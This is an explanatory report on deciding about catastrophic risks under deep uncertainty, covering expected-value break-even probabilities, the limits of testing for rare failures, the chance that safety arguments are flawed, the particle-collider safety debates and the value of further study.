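# Deciding about catastrophic risks under deep uncertainty, and whether more analysis can settle the decision

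## The decision and what makes its uncertainty deep

Someone deciding about a catastrophic risk under deep uncertainty must choose whether to take a step that might cause an irreversible disaster, when the people who have studied the danger cannot say with confidence how likely it is. Physicists have faced such a choice before starting new particle colliders. Regulators and governments face it in pathogen research, nuclear power, climate policy and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Economists, philosophers and policy analysts who have written about these decisions disagree about when a decision-maker should stop asking for analysis and act.

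In an early case, physicists at Los Alamos, the American wartime weapons laboratory, wondered whether the heat of a nuclear explosion might start fusion reactions in the nitrogen of the air and burn the whole atmosphere. In 1946, a year after the first test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller calculated in a Los Alamos report that a heated region of air would lose energy to radiation faster than the reactions could supply it. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they ended by calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Anyone deciding on the next, larger bomb therefore had to consider an irreversible step using a report that was reassuring but recommended more study.

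The choice is simplest for particle colliders. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that people can avoid any risk from a collider by not turning it on. They ask the reader to imagine a report that gives the probability of catastrophe as one in a billion. The report may be wrong, but even a reader who trusts it needs to know how low a probability is low enough. Kent (2003) remarked in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that nobody seemed to have examined that question seriously.

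### Expected value and the break-even probability

The usual tool is expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Kent applies it to the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. One group of physicists had argued that the chance of the collider destroying the Earth during its ten years of running was below two in 100 million. Multiplying that limit by the six billion people then alive gives an upper limit of 120 expected deaths. The most likely number of deaths was still zero, and the true risk may also have been zero, because the physicists had calculated an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. But Kent thinks the collider would clearly never have won political approval if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

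A count of deaths leaves out whatever good the experiment might do. To include it, decision theorists draw up a table, which *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) describes as the starting point of any formal calculation. The table has a row for each available act, a column for each way the world might turn out, and an outcome in each cell. This report uses a small version as its running example, with the same numbers throughout.

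| | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | gain of 1 | loss of 1,000,000 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

The probability of the right-hand column is one in a billion, according to one report. The units of loss and gain are arbitrary because only the ratio of loss to gain affects the choice.

Write *p* for the probability of catastrophe, *G* for the gain and *L* for the size of the loss. Going ahead then has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*, which rearranges to *G* − *p*(*G* + *L*). Refusing is worth 0. The two are equal when

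*p* = *G* / (*G* + *L*).

This is the break-even probability. Going ahead has a higher expected value than refusing only when the probability of catastrophe is below it. In the running example it is 1 / 1,000,001, or about one in a million. At the report's figure of one in a billion, the risk of catastrophe lowers the expected value of going ahead by only a thousandth, to about 0.999. At one in 100,000, the expected value is about −9. The true probability could be nearly a thousand times the reported one before someone who maximises expected value ought to refuse.

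When the loss is much larger than the gain, the break-even probability is very close to *G* / *L*, so making the loss ten times as large cuts that probability to about a tenth. Price (2023) makes the same point in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, arguing that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to present harms, and he thought its editors had overlooked this principle.

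The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer the values behind a threshold. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist in the bomb project, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have called off the tests had the chance of global catastrophe exceeded three in a million. Someone who treats that figure as the break-even probability values the loss at roughly 330,000 times the gain. Kent finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced a risk estimate to compare with Compton's limit. The limit itself, however, is a judgement about what is at stake, and such judgements differ enormously. Counting only the living, the end of humanity would mean the loss of billions of lives. By Kent's admittedly crude estimate, including the generations who might live during the billion years the Earth has left makes the loss ten million times larger, and so makes the tolerable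 probability ten million times smaller.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

This arithmetic needs a value for *p*, and a distinction from economics bears on whether there is one. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for situations in which people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past records, as with insurance. He called everything else "uncertainty", and thought it usually arises because the situation is too nearly unique to belong to any such group. A collider of unprecedented energy is uncertain in this sense, because there are no records from earlier colliders like it.

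Knight did not think the distinction between risk and uncertainty always affected how people act. He observed that a person facing a single decision turns an opinion into odds and regards them like any other odds. That may be adequate for a merchant risking his own money, but it works less well when many parties must live with the result and each has formed a different opinion.

The term "deep uncertainty" is defined in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) by Lempert, Popper and Bankes, who worked at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. They called uncertainty deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the models that describe how the main driving forces interact, the probability distributions for the key variables in those models, or how to value the outcomes. Helgeson includes ignorance of the outcomes themselves. For decisions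 about catastrophe, uncertainty can be defined as deep when the parties do not know, or do not agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the full list of outcomes. Disagreements about value are then treated as disagreements about the size of the loss, which raise or lower the break-even probability.

Catastrophes usually fall under this definition. In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, Farber (2022) explains that analysts often cannot quantify them because some, such as runaway AI or a climate tipping point, are unprecedented. Others, such as a global pandemic from a novel virus, are so rare that there is too little data to use.

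### The probability, the model and the list of outcomes

Someone can be ignorant of one of these and fairly sure of the others, and the Los Alamos report contains an example of each gap. The report had no measurement of how readily two nitrogen nuclei react. This number was missing from an otherwise trusted model, so the calculation used assumptions that exaggerated the danger wherever knowledge ran out. Even with extravagant assumptions about nitrogen, the energy lost exceeded the energy the reactions produced.

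They also had to assume a way for the reaction to travel through the air, and they admitted a remote chance that some less simple mode of burning might sustain itself. Better measurements of nitrogen would not have removed that doubt, because it concerned the model that used the measurements. A second model does not always help. Farber argues that when two models have completely different implications, probably nobody understands the process, and the truth may resemble neither model.

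The list of possible outcomes may also be incomplete. The calculation dealt with one outcome, the burning of the atmosphere. On the last page, the authors add that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still cause an earth-shock and radioactive contamination of catastrophic extent. An unlisted outcome, a possible consequence that nobody has described, is harder to deal with. Knight ended his own catalogue of uncertainties with such outcomes, occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement.

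In the table above, an unknown probability is a blank at the head of a column, and doubt about the model is doubt about any method of filling in that blank. An unlisted outcome is a missing column, and the break-even formula doesn't include it.

Even the simplest of these gaps can be wide. The builders of the space shuttle *Challenger* knew the machine well but had no large statistical trials to draw on. Price recalls that after the shuttle was lost in 1986, NASA's management told the official inquiry it had aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about one in 100 launches. An error of that size, a factor of a thousand, would raise the probability in the running example from one in a billion to the break-even point.

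### Irreversibility

With novel risks, Price notes, nobody can learn by trial and error. In most dangerous trades, by contrast, people learn from accidents or cover the losses from other earnings. Aviation and surgery, for example, have checklists that draw on long experience. Knight showed that a business that knows the odds can spread its losses over many ventures until they become a fixed cost.

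An irreversible catastrophe takes away both remedies, because no later venture can make up for the loss and there may be nobody left to apply the lesson. Knight allowed for this. He found it hard to imagine an intelligent person treating any one decision as wholly isolated from the rest of their life, except where their whole fortune or life was at stake.

We learn less about a risk from safe experience than from failures we can study. Suppose that each run of an experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. The probability of a thousand safe runs in a row would then be 99.9 per cent. If the chance per run were one in a billion, that probability would be 99.9999 per cent. An observer who has seen a thousand safe runs can therefore hardly tell which risk is the true one, even though the experiment would only break even at the higher risk and would be clearly worth doing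 at the lower one.

Refusal is usually the easier step to reverse. A laboratory that leaves its collider off this year can switch it on next year. Climate policy is different. Lempert and colleagues stress that greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for decades or centuries and that power plants run for decades once built, so putting off a decision also has lasting consequences. The running example, in which refusing yields exactly 0, therefore fits colliders better than climate policy.

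Official guidance has long linked irreversibility to the call for more study. In 2003 instructions that Farber quotes, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to consider additional research before making a rule if uncertainty significantly affected the conclusion about net benefits. The office saw particular value in further information where investments are large or irreversible. For cases too uncertain for probabilities, it suggested presenting a range of plausible scenarios, but Farber complains that it gave almost no advice on what to do with them.

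### What it would mean to settle the decision

Whether more research can settle a decision depends on what "settle" means. People often mean that every informed party accepts the same choice. Lempert and colleagues grant that scientists might reach a consensus on a physical quantity, such as the climate's sensitivity to greenhouse gases, that is firm enough to convince any reasonable party. They see no such prospect for equally important quantities such as the likelihood that new technology will make cutting emissions cheap. They also expect contending parties to choose whichever probabilities best support their existing positions. More than twenty years later, Lempert (2025) still warned in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that expert advice in the form of predictions can undermine trust under these conditions. Even when all parties agree, they may share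 the same mistake.

A decision can also be settled without resolving the factual dispute, if the right choice is the same under every reasonable assumption. Suppose one adviser puts the probability in the running example at one in a billion and another at one in ten million. Their estimates differ a hundredfold, but both are below break-even, so going ahead is the right choice under either. If a third adviser argues, with equally good reasons, for one in 10,000, the choice is open again. Lempert and colleagues would test a policy for this property by having a computer search for plausible futures in which it fails. The result depends on which futures the search covers, and someone has to decide which assumptions are reasonable.

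In the remaining sense, no affordable further study would change the choice. Suppose a decision-maker estimates the risk at one in ten million, and the worst result from the best available study would raise her estimate to one in two million. That is still below one in a million, so she would go ahead whatever the study found and has no reason to commission it for this choice. The same can be true of a decision-maker who would refuse. It can also be true when the parties remain bitterly divided, if no feasible measurement bears on what they disagree about.

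Writers have proposed four main approaches to these decisions. The first is to keep analysing as long as another study might improve the choice by more than it costs. The second, precaution, is to hold back or add safeguards while a serious possibility of catastrophe remains, without waiting for proof. The third is to use rules that need no single probability and compare the options across a range of probabilities or by their worst outcomes. The fourth is to commit in advance, in a way that is hard to undo, to a specific response if stated conditions arise later.

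## What a safety analysis can and cannot show

All four approaches start with a safety analysis, which is a study, test or argument meant to show how likely the catastrophe is. In the running example, the decision-maker needs to know whether that probability is above or below about one in a million. Testing can rarely establish a probability that small, and when people use an argument instead, the argument may be wrong.

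### How many trials a small probability needs

Suppose that every trial of a device has the same probability *p* of failing and that the trials do not affect one another. The probability of *n* trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean record is possible at any failure rate below 100 per cent, but it makes high rates hard to believe. Statisticians usually draw the line at the rate that would produce such a record only one time in 20:

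(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

Under the rule of three, if *n* trials produce no failures, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article in a medical journal, recommends the rule to surgeons and takes it from *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*, a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley. A surgeon who has performed a new operation 100 times without a death can rule out only death rates above about 3 per cent. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes three million trials without a failure, or nearly six years at one trial a minute. Lowering it to one in a billion takes three billion trials, or 5,700 years at the same rate.

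The upper 95 per cent limit is easy to misuse in an expected-value calculation. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using it to be conservative may backfire. In the running example, a million clean trials give an upper limit of three in a million, and at that rate going ahead has an expected value of about −2. Someone who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would expect a rate of about one in a million after the same trials, at which going ahead almost exactly breaks even. Another standard starting point, the Jeffreys prior, gives half that rate and an expected value of about +0.5. Winkler and colleagues prefer that people put everything they know about the device into their starting estimate. That seems right, but it means the decision no longer depends on the trials alone.

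In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg called questions that run into this difficulty "trans-scientific". They are questions of fact that people can state in scientific language but science cannot answer. One of his examples was low-level radiation. A dose of 30 roentgens of X-rays doubles the natural mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that regulators then accepted for the public, would raise the rate by half a per cent. Detecting such a small rise with 95 per cent confidence would take about 8 billion mice, and 60 per cent confidence would take 195 million. Even at thirty times the dose, experimenters would need about 10 million mice, and they would then have to extrapolate from mice to people.

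Weinberg thought that very rare accidents raised the same problem. To estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident, engineers drew up trees of component failures and combined the known failure rates of the parts. They got about one in ten million per reactor per year. Weinberg remarked that checking this directly would mean building perhaps 1,000 reactors and running them for 10,000 years. Even if no catastrophic accident happened in that time, the rule of three would only put an upper bound of three in ten million on the rate. He also noted that nobody could prove the trees included every conceivable way for a reactor to fail.

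A letter replying to Weinberg in the journal *Minerva* criticized him for mixing up questions that science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. His own account of the mice and the reactors suggests a third kind, questions that science could conceivably answer with enough time and money, but only through impractically large experiments.

Software faces this limit too, even though a computer can run tests day and night. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a typical requirement where lives depend on a computer. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in ten billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see one failure if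 they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two ways of reducing the testing needed. One is to extrapolate from how fast a program improves as programmers repair it. In an experiment they reanalysed, one program's failure rate per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to under 0.1 per cent after the sixth. Even if that trend continued to the required level, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

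The other is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers may make mistakes at the same difficult points. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more coincident failures than would be expected if the failures were independent. Testers also can't confirm that coincident failures are rare enough. If one occurs every ten million hours, testers could run the system for a century and probably never see it.

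These results are for systems that process inputs several times a second. If a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli allow that testers could check it in about 16 months. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) similarly argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood) found that the levels of reliability engineers can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". Anyone who needs a stronger claim has to reason about how the system works, for example by proving mathematically that a program meets its specification.

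### The chance that the argument is wrong

A claim that rests on reasoning depends on the reasoning being sound. Ord and colleagues write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the statement that the safety argument is sound. The people who wrote the report in the running example have estimated P(*X* | *A*), the probability of catastrophe if their argument is sound. The decision-maker needs P(*X*), the probability of catastrophe whether or not it is. A catastrophe can happen with a sound argument or with a flawed one, so its total probability is the sum of the two cases:

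P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

By way of illustration, they suppose that the argument looks very solid and has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. They also suppose that a catastrophe would be unlikely even then, again with a probability of one in a thousand. With the reported figure of one in a billion, this gives

P(*X*) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

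The risk is now just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. In the running example this is slightly above the break-even probability, and the expected value of going ahead falls from about +0.999 to about −0.001.

Almost all of the risk in this sum comes from the possibility of a flaw in the argument, so refining the reported figure hardly helps. Even if the reported probability of catastrophe were zero, the total would still be one in a million, slightly above the break-even figure of one in 1,000,001. A slightly more reliable argument would help more. If the chance of a flaw were one in 1,100, the total would fall to about 0.91 in a million and going ahead would again have a positive expected value.

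Doubts of this kind matter much less for ordinary risks. Ord and colleagues observe that allowing for a flaw in a report may change a risk estimate of 10 per cent to 10.001 per cent, while the same allowance would double an estimate of 0.001 per cent. The stakes also have to be high for these doubts to matter. An additional one-in-a-million chance of harm deserves attention if the harm is a billion deaths, but not if it is a house fire.

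### Theories, models and calculations

Risk analysts commonly separate doubt about a model from doubt about the numbers that go into it. Ord and colleagues find this too crude because it omits errors in the arithmetic and in the background science. They divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. Someone estimating whether an asteroid will hit the Earth might take Newton's mechanics as the theory. The model would include the positions, speeds and masses of particular bodies, and would either include or leave out the other planets. The calculations would then give the chance of impact.

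Theories and models need only be adequate for the task. Newton's mechanics is good enough for many purposes, though not for electrons in an atom. If *T* means that the theory is adequate, *M* that the model is and *C* that the calculations are correct, then

P(*A*) = P(*T*) P(*M* | *T*) P(*C*),

assuming that mistakes in calculation are equally likely whatever the theory and model. Three components that are each 99.9 per cent reliable therefore make an argument that is about 99.7 per cent reliable.

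"Probing the Improbable" gives Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth as an example of a failed theory. Kelvin calculated from the planet's temperature and the conduction of heat that it was between 20 and 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew that radioactivity supplies additional heat, so a more careful calculation would not have exposed the omission. Today the same omission would be a failure of the model, because the theory now includes radioactive heating.

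The Castle Bravo nuclear test of March 1954 shows how a model can fail even when its designers understand the theory. Designers at Los Alamos, where physicists had earlier studied whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15. They had left out the contribution of lithium-7, a material in the bomb that supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. This case is more worrying than Kelvin's for decisions about catastrophe, because the designers were specialists in a mature science and knew that a mistake could kill people.

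Calculation errors are the easiest to count. Ord and colleagues used studies of hospital drug charts, where staff have strong reasons to calculate correctly, to estimate that dose errors occur in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases. They thought risk analysts would be more careful, though not by many orders of magnitude, and chose one mistake per thousand simple calculations as a reasonable guess. Other surveys they cite found errors in roughly 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, and in about 88 per cent of spreadsheets in real use. Software errors can also go unnoticed. Programmers took nine years to find one in a search routine in the standard Java library, because it appeared only with very large lists.

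Ord and colleagues used retractions to estimate how often whole papers are seriously flawed. A 2007 study of a large biomedical database found that journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers. The study estimated that the rate would be between 100 and 1,000 in every 100,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. But some retractions are for misconduct, and many flaws would not change a paper's conclusion, so the retraction rate could either understate or overstate the chance that a safety report's conclusion is wrong.

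### The arguments about colliders

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven started up, physicists considered three ways it might destroy the Earth. A collision might tip empty space into a lower-energy state, which would then spread at the speed of light. It might create a black hole. Or it might produce a "strangelet", a lump of hypothetical matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. No laboratory could run enough trials to exclude these outcomes, but a great many similar collisions had already occurred in nature.

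Jaffe, Busza and colleagues set out this cosmic-ray argument in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (2000). Cosmic rays are fast particles from space that collide with one another and with anything in their path. Earlier work by Piet Hut and Martin Rees implied that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had occurred in the region of the universe whose effects could have reached us. RHIC would add only 2 × 10¹¹. If none of the natural collisions had altered empty space, the chance that RHIC would do so was below about 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Similarly, iron nuclei had struck iron on the Moon's surface some 10²⁸ times without destroying the Moon.

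This works like the rule of three with a very large *n*, provided the natural trials resemble the planned ones. For strangelets, the resemblance is imperfect. RHIC would collide gold with gold, and gold is much rarer than iron both in cosmic rays and on the Moon. Its beams would also meet head-on, so a strangelet might come out almost at rest, whereas one made on the Moon would be moving fast and might break up before it did any harm. Kent reports that the team's limits on the risk over ten years ranged from 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, depending on its assumptions.

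Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz tried to avoid the problem of speed by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space, where some strangelets would emerge slowly. Gas clouds would sweep these up and carry them into newly forming stars, which would then explode. Astronomers see only a few such explosions per galaxy in a thousand years. From this, the three physicists derived the ten-year limit of two in 100 million that Kent used to calculate his figure of 120 expected deaths.

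Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 per cent. They say this would easily overshadow the risk estimate, but that comparison is slightly hasty, because an error in the argument would not by itself destroy the Earth. The 0.3 per cent must first be multiplied by the chance of catastrophe given an error. The possibility of error outweighs the risk estimate only if that chance is above about one in 150,000.

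Kent had looked for such errors before RHIC's safety case was widely tested. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), he argued that anyone who claims the risk is below, say, one in 100 million must be at least that confident in every assumption behind the claim. Scientists can usually ignore an idea with a 1 per cent chance of being right, but here even a one-in-a-million chance of error mattered. He then listed ways the assumptions could fail. For example, strangelets might last longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years. Those made in space would then decay before they reached a star, while those made at RHIC could still destroy the Earth.

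Jaffe and colleagues conceded that sufficiently unlikely assumptions would make the limits from the Moon and the stars irrelevant, but objected that no limit is possible for someone who accepts arbitrarily poor physics. They said their case rested mainly on theory. Disaster would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, small strangelets to last long enough, collisions to produce them, and the stable kind to carry a negative charge. Experts considered each condition unlikely. Their judgments are a good reason to think the danger remote, but they do not provide a numerical estimate of the risk. The theoretical case is not wholly separate from the astronomical evidence, because a mistake in the theory might also undermine the limits from the Moon and the stars, as Kent noted.

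Some of the physicists also misread their own results. Dar and his colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that this means 50 million ten-year runs, and that a risk of up to two in 100 million per run is consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth over the whole period. In the first version of their review, Jaffe's team described a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but they removed the phrase after Kent criticised it.

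Nobody corrected a deeper flaw until RHIC had been running for five years. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that people can only observe that their own planet has survived. Even if most regions of the universe were sterilised every 10,000 years, any observers would find themselves in a region that had been lucky so far. The Earth's long survival is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

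Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument by looking at objects whose destruction would have left people alive to notice it. The other planets have not turned into black holes or strange matter, which astronomers would have detected from their gravity, and some visible stars are more than ten billion years old. A change in empty space is harder to rule out, because it would arrive at the speed of light, without warning. To limit that risk, they used the date at which the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If such events were frequent, few regions would last long enough to produce planets that late, and most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. They concluded, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that natural catastrophes of this sort happen at most about once in a billion years. The Brookhaven review gave a figure of at least a thousand natural triggers for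 every artificial one, so they put the yearly risk from colliders below one in a trillion.

Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, found a "fundamental error" in the repair as Tegmark and Bostrom first published it. An asteroid or strangelet cannot destroy a planet before it exists. If the danger begins only when a planet forms, it affects early and late planets equally, so the Earth's formation date gives no information about it. In an extended version, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date only for changes in empty space, and thanked Kent, among others, for spotting loopholes. They kept the limit of one in a trillion. Kent disputed that limit too, because on the Jaffe team's most cautious assumptions natural triggers outnumbered artificial ones by only ten to one.

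So the specialists who wrote the safety case made a mistake about evidence, and so did the people who corrected them. But none of the corrections gave a positive reason to expect a disaster. If an argument for safety is flawed, the danger may still be as remote as it was before anyone made the argument, which is a reason to keep P(*X* | not *A*) low.

*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) makes a better-constructed argument in response to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider at CERN would create microscopic black holes that grew. Several theories imply that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once. One that did not evaporate could be dangerous when made in a collider, yet harmless when made by cosmic rays, only if it shed its electric charge. The physics that would let it shed charge is closely related to the physics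 that would make it evaporate. Giddings and Mangano calculated that even if the black holes were stable and neutral, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet has left, or those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs, dense old stars that astronomers can see have lasted for billions of years.

Each layer matters only if the previous ones fail. If each had a one-in-100 chance of being wrong, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. Ord and colleagues praise this structure but rightly give no such figure, because the failures may not be independent. Physicists share training and theory, much as Knight and Leveson's programmers shared a sense of which parts of a problem were easy. Arguments that rest on the same assumptions may have a shared blind spot, a flaw common to several analyses that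 repeating them does not reveal. The white-dwarf argument is valuable because it draws on observations that the other two do not use, though it still needs a model of how a black hole behaves inside a star.

Ord and colleagues were not fully satisfied with the safety report. They supposed, for illustration, that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the machine. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of a flawed argument multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw, P(not *A*) × P(*X* | not *A*), then had to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one in 10,000 arguments of this quality had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they thought nobody had argued for a figure that low. They concluded that the report should not be the final word, and that estimating the missing quantities would need experts from outside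 physics.

### Objections to the formula

Ord and colleagues accept, for middling estimates, the objection that doubt about an argument could lower the estimated risk as well as raise it. But when the reported risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower and could be much higher, so almost any risk assumed for the case where the argument is flawed raises the overall estimate. By the same reasoning, doubt about a report that disaster is nearly certain should lower the estimate.

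Critics also say that the formula makes the search for safety hopeless, because any argument may be flawed, and that it would rule out even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply to the first objection that a second, independent argument reduces the remaining doubt, although it cannot remove it.

The method also applies to their own paper, which may be wrong. They accept this and suppose, very pessimistically, that there is a 90 per cent chance that people should take reported probabilities at face value after all. The estimate is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million. That is still a hundred times the reported figure, which is enough to defend their claim that such figures are too low. But it does not justify refusal in the running example, because one in ten million is well below break-even and the expected value of going ahead returns to about +0.9.

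### Estimating the chance of a flaw

Whether to go ahead in the running example thus depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Retraction rates are the nearest thing to data on P(not *A*). Keeping the chance of catastrophe given a flaw at one in a thousand, and changing only the chance of a flaw, gives these results:

| Chance of a flaw | Basis in the retraction data | Probability of catastrophe | Expected value of going ahead |
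|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 in 100,000 | Raw rate | 6.4 in 100 million | +0.94 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Adjusted rate, low end | Just over 1 in a million | −0.001 |
| 1 in 100 | Adjusted rate, high end | 1 in 100,000 | −9 |

One set of retractions can therefore support going ahead, indifference or a firm refusal. The retractions are also of biomedical papers, and Ord and colleagues suspect that papers in the hard sciences contain fewer errors. Earlier safety reports on similar experiments would be a closer comparison, but there are few of these, and Castle Bravo and RHIC became well known because something was wrong with them. An analyst can instead estimate the reliability of the theory, model and calculations separately, or go through an argument step by step, as with the 30 steps of the strangelet estimate. Critics can then at least see which step to attack, though the list won't include a step that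 everyone has forgotten.

P(*X* | not *A*) is even harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues say most people would admit to having very little idea of its value. A reasonable starting point is how likely a well-informed person would have thought the catastrophe was if they had not seen the argument. For strangelets, that person would still know that several unlikely conditions must hold at once. For a machine whose designers have no theory of how it could fail, they would know much less, and one in a thousand might be too low. In the running example, if P(*X* | not *A*) were one in a million, even a one-in-100 chance of a flaw in the argument would leave the total risk near one in 100 million, and going ahead would clearly be worthwhile.

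Some checks give indirect evidence about these quantities. If a model also predicts smaller and more frequent accidents, analysts can compare those predictions with the record. Ord and colleagues also propose that one team assess the risk while another tries to demonstrate a danger, with each criticising the other's work. Kent had recommended a similar division of labour for RHIC. Ord and colleagues think such methods could often make an error less likely by several orders of magnitude, but they cite no trial in which anyone measured the reduction.

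Weinberg thought that scientists in these disputes had one crucial duty, which was to make clear where science ends. He saw that this was hard for people with a position to defend. In the dispute over low-level radiation, neither side would quite admit that the question was unresolvable. For a collider, the duty would mean publishing each limit with the assumptions behind it and the authors' confidence in each assumption. Kent complained that neither group behind the RHIC papers had tried to quantify that confidence.

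## The case for further analysis

In the running example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw in the report puts the expected value of going ahead slightly below break-even, so the decision-maker refuses and gives up a gain she would almost certainly have received. Now suppose someone offers to check the report. Decision analysts, who apply expected value to practical choices, consider a study worth doing exactly when some possible result would change her choice and the expected gain from being able to change it exceeds the study's cost.

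### What a study is worth

The value of information is how much the expected value of a decision rises if the decision-maker does a study first. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* lists the slightly different measures used by the concept's originators. Schlaifer used expected money in 1959, Raiffa and Schlaifer used expected utility in 1961, and Howard used the highest price a person should pay for the information. The three measures agree for someone who weighs gains and losses in proportion to their size, as in the running example.

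In a 1966 paper reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson 1984), Howard worked through a company's bid for a contract. The company's own costs may be anything from 0 to 1 and its rivals' lowest bid anything from 0 to 2, with every value equally likely. Its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96, or about 0.28. Howard then imagined a clairvoyant who could reveal either number. Learning its own costs would add only 1/96 to the company's expected profit. Learning the rivals' lowest bid would add 27/96, because the company could then control whether it won the contract. Learning both would add 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the two.

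No real study of a quantity can be worth more than the clairvoyant's exact answer. In the running example, learning the exact probability of catastrophe if the report is sound would be worth nothing, because the decision-maker would refuse even if that probability were zero. Learning whether the report is sound would be worth about 0.998, because she could go ahead if it was and refuse if it was not.

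### Good's theorem

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence if a probability based on less is equally correct relative to the evidence it uses. The statistician I. J. Good answered him in 1967 by proving that evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision if gathering it takes no money, time or other resources. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back through Savage's 1954 statistics textbook and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Hosiasson to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

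Suppose that the decision-maker must choose an act *a*, that the world is in one of several states *s*, and that V(*a*, *s*) is the value of the outcome. A study will produce one of several results *r*. Write P(*s*, *r*) for the probability that the state is *s* and the result is *r*. If she decides now, she must choose one act for all the results the study might have had:

value of deciding now = maxₐ Σᵣ Σₛ P(*s*, *r*) V(*a*, *s*).

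If she does the study first, she can choose the best act for whichever result she gets. Weighting each result by its probability gives

value of studying first = Σᵣ maxₐ Σₛ P(*s*, *r*) V(*a*, *s*).

The two lines differ only in whether she picks the best act before or after the sum over results. Let *a*\* be the best act if she decides now. She can still choose *a*\* after any result, so the act she then chooses is at least as good for that result as *a*\*. Summing over the results shows that studying first has at least as high an expected value as deciding now. It is strictly higher unless the same act is best after every result, and the analysts' rule comes from this condition. The theorem concerns only expectations, so a particular study may still mislead her.

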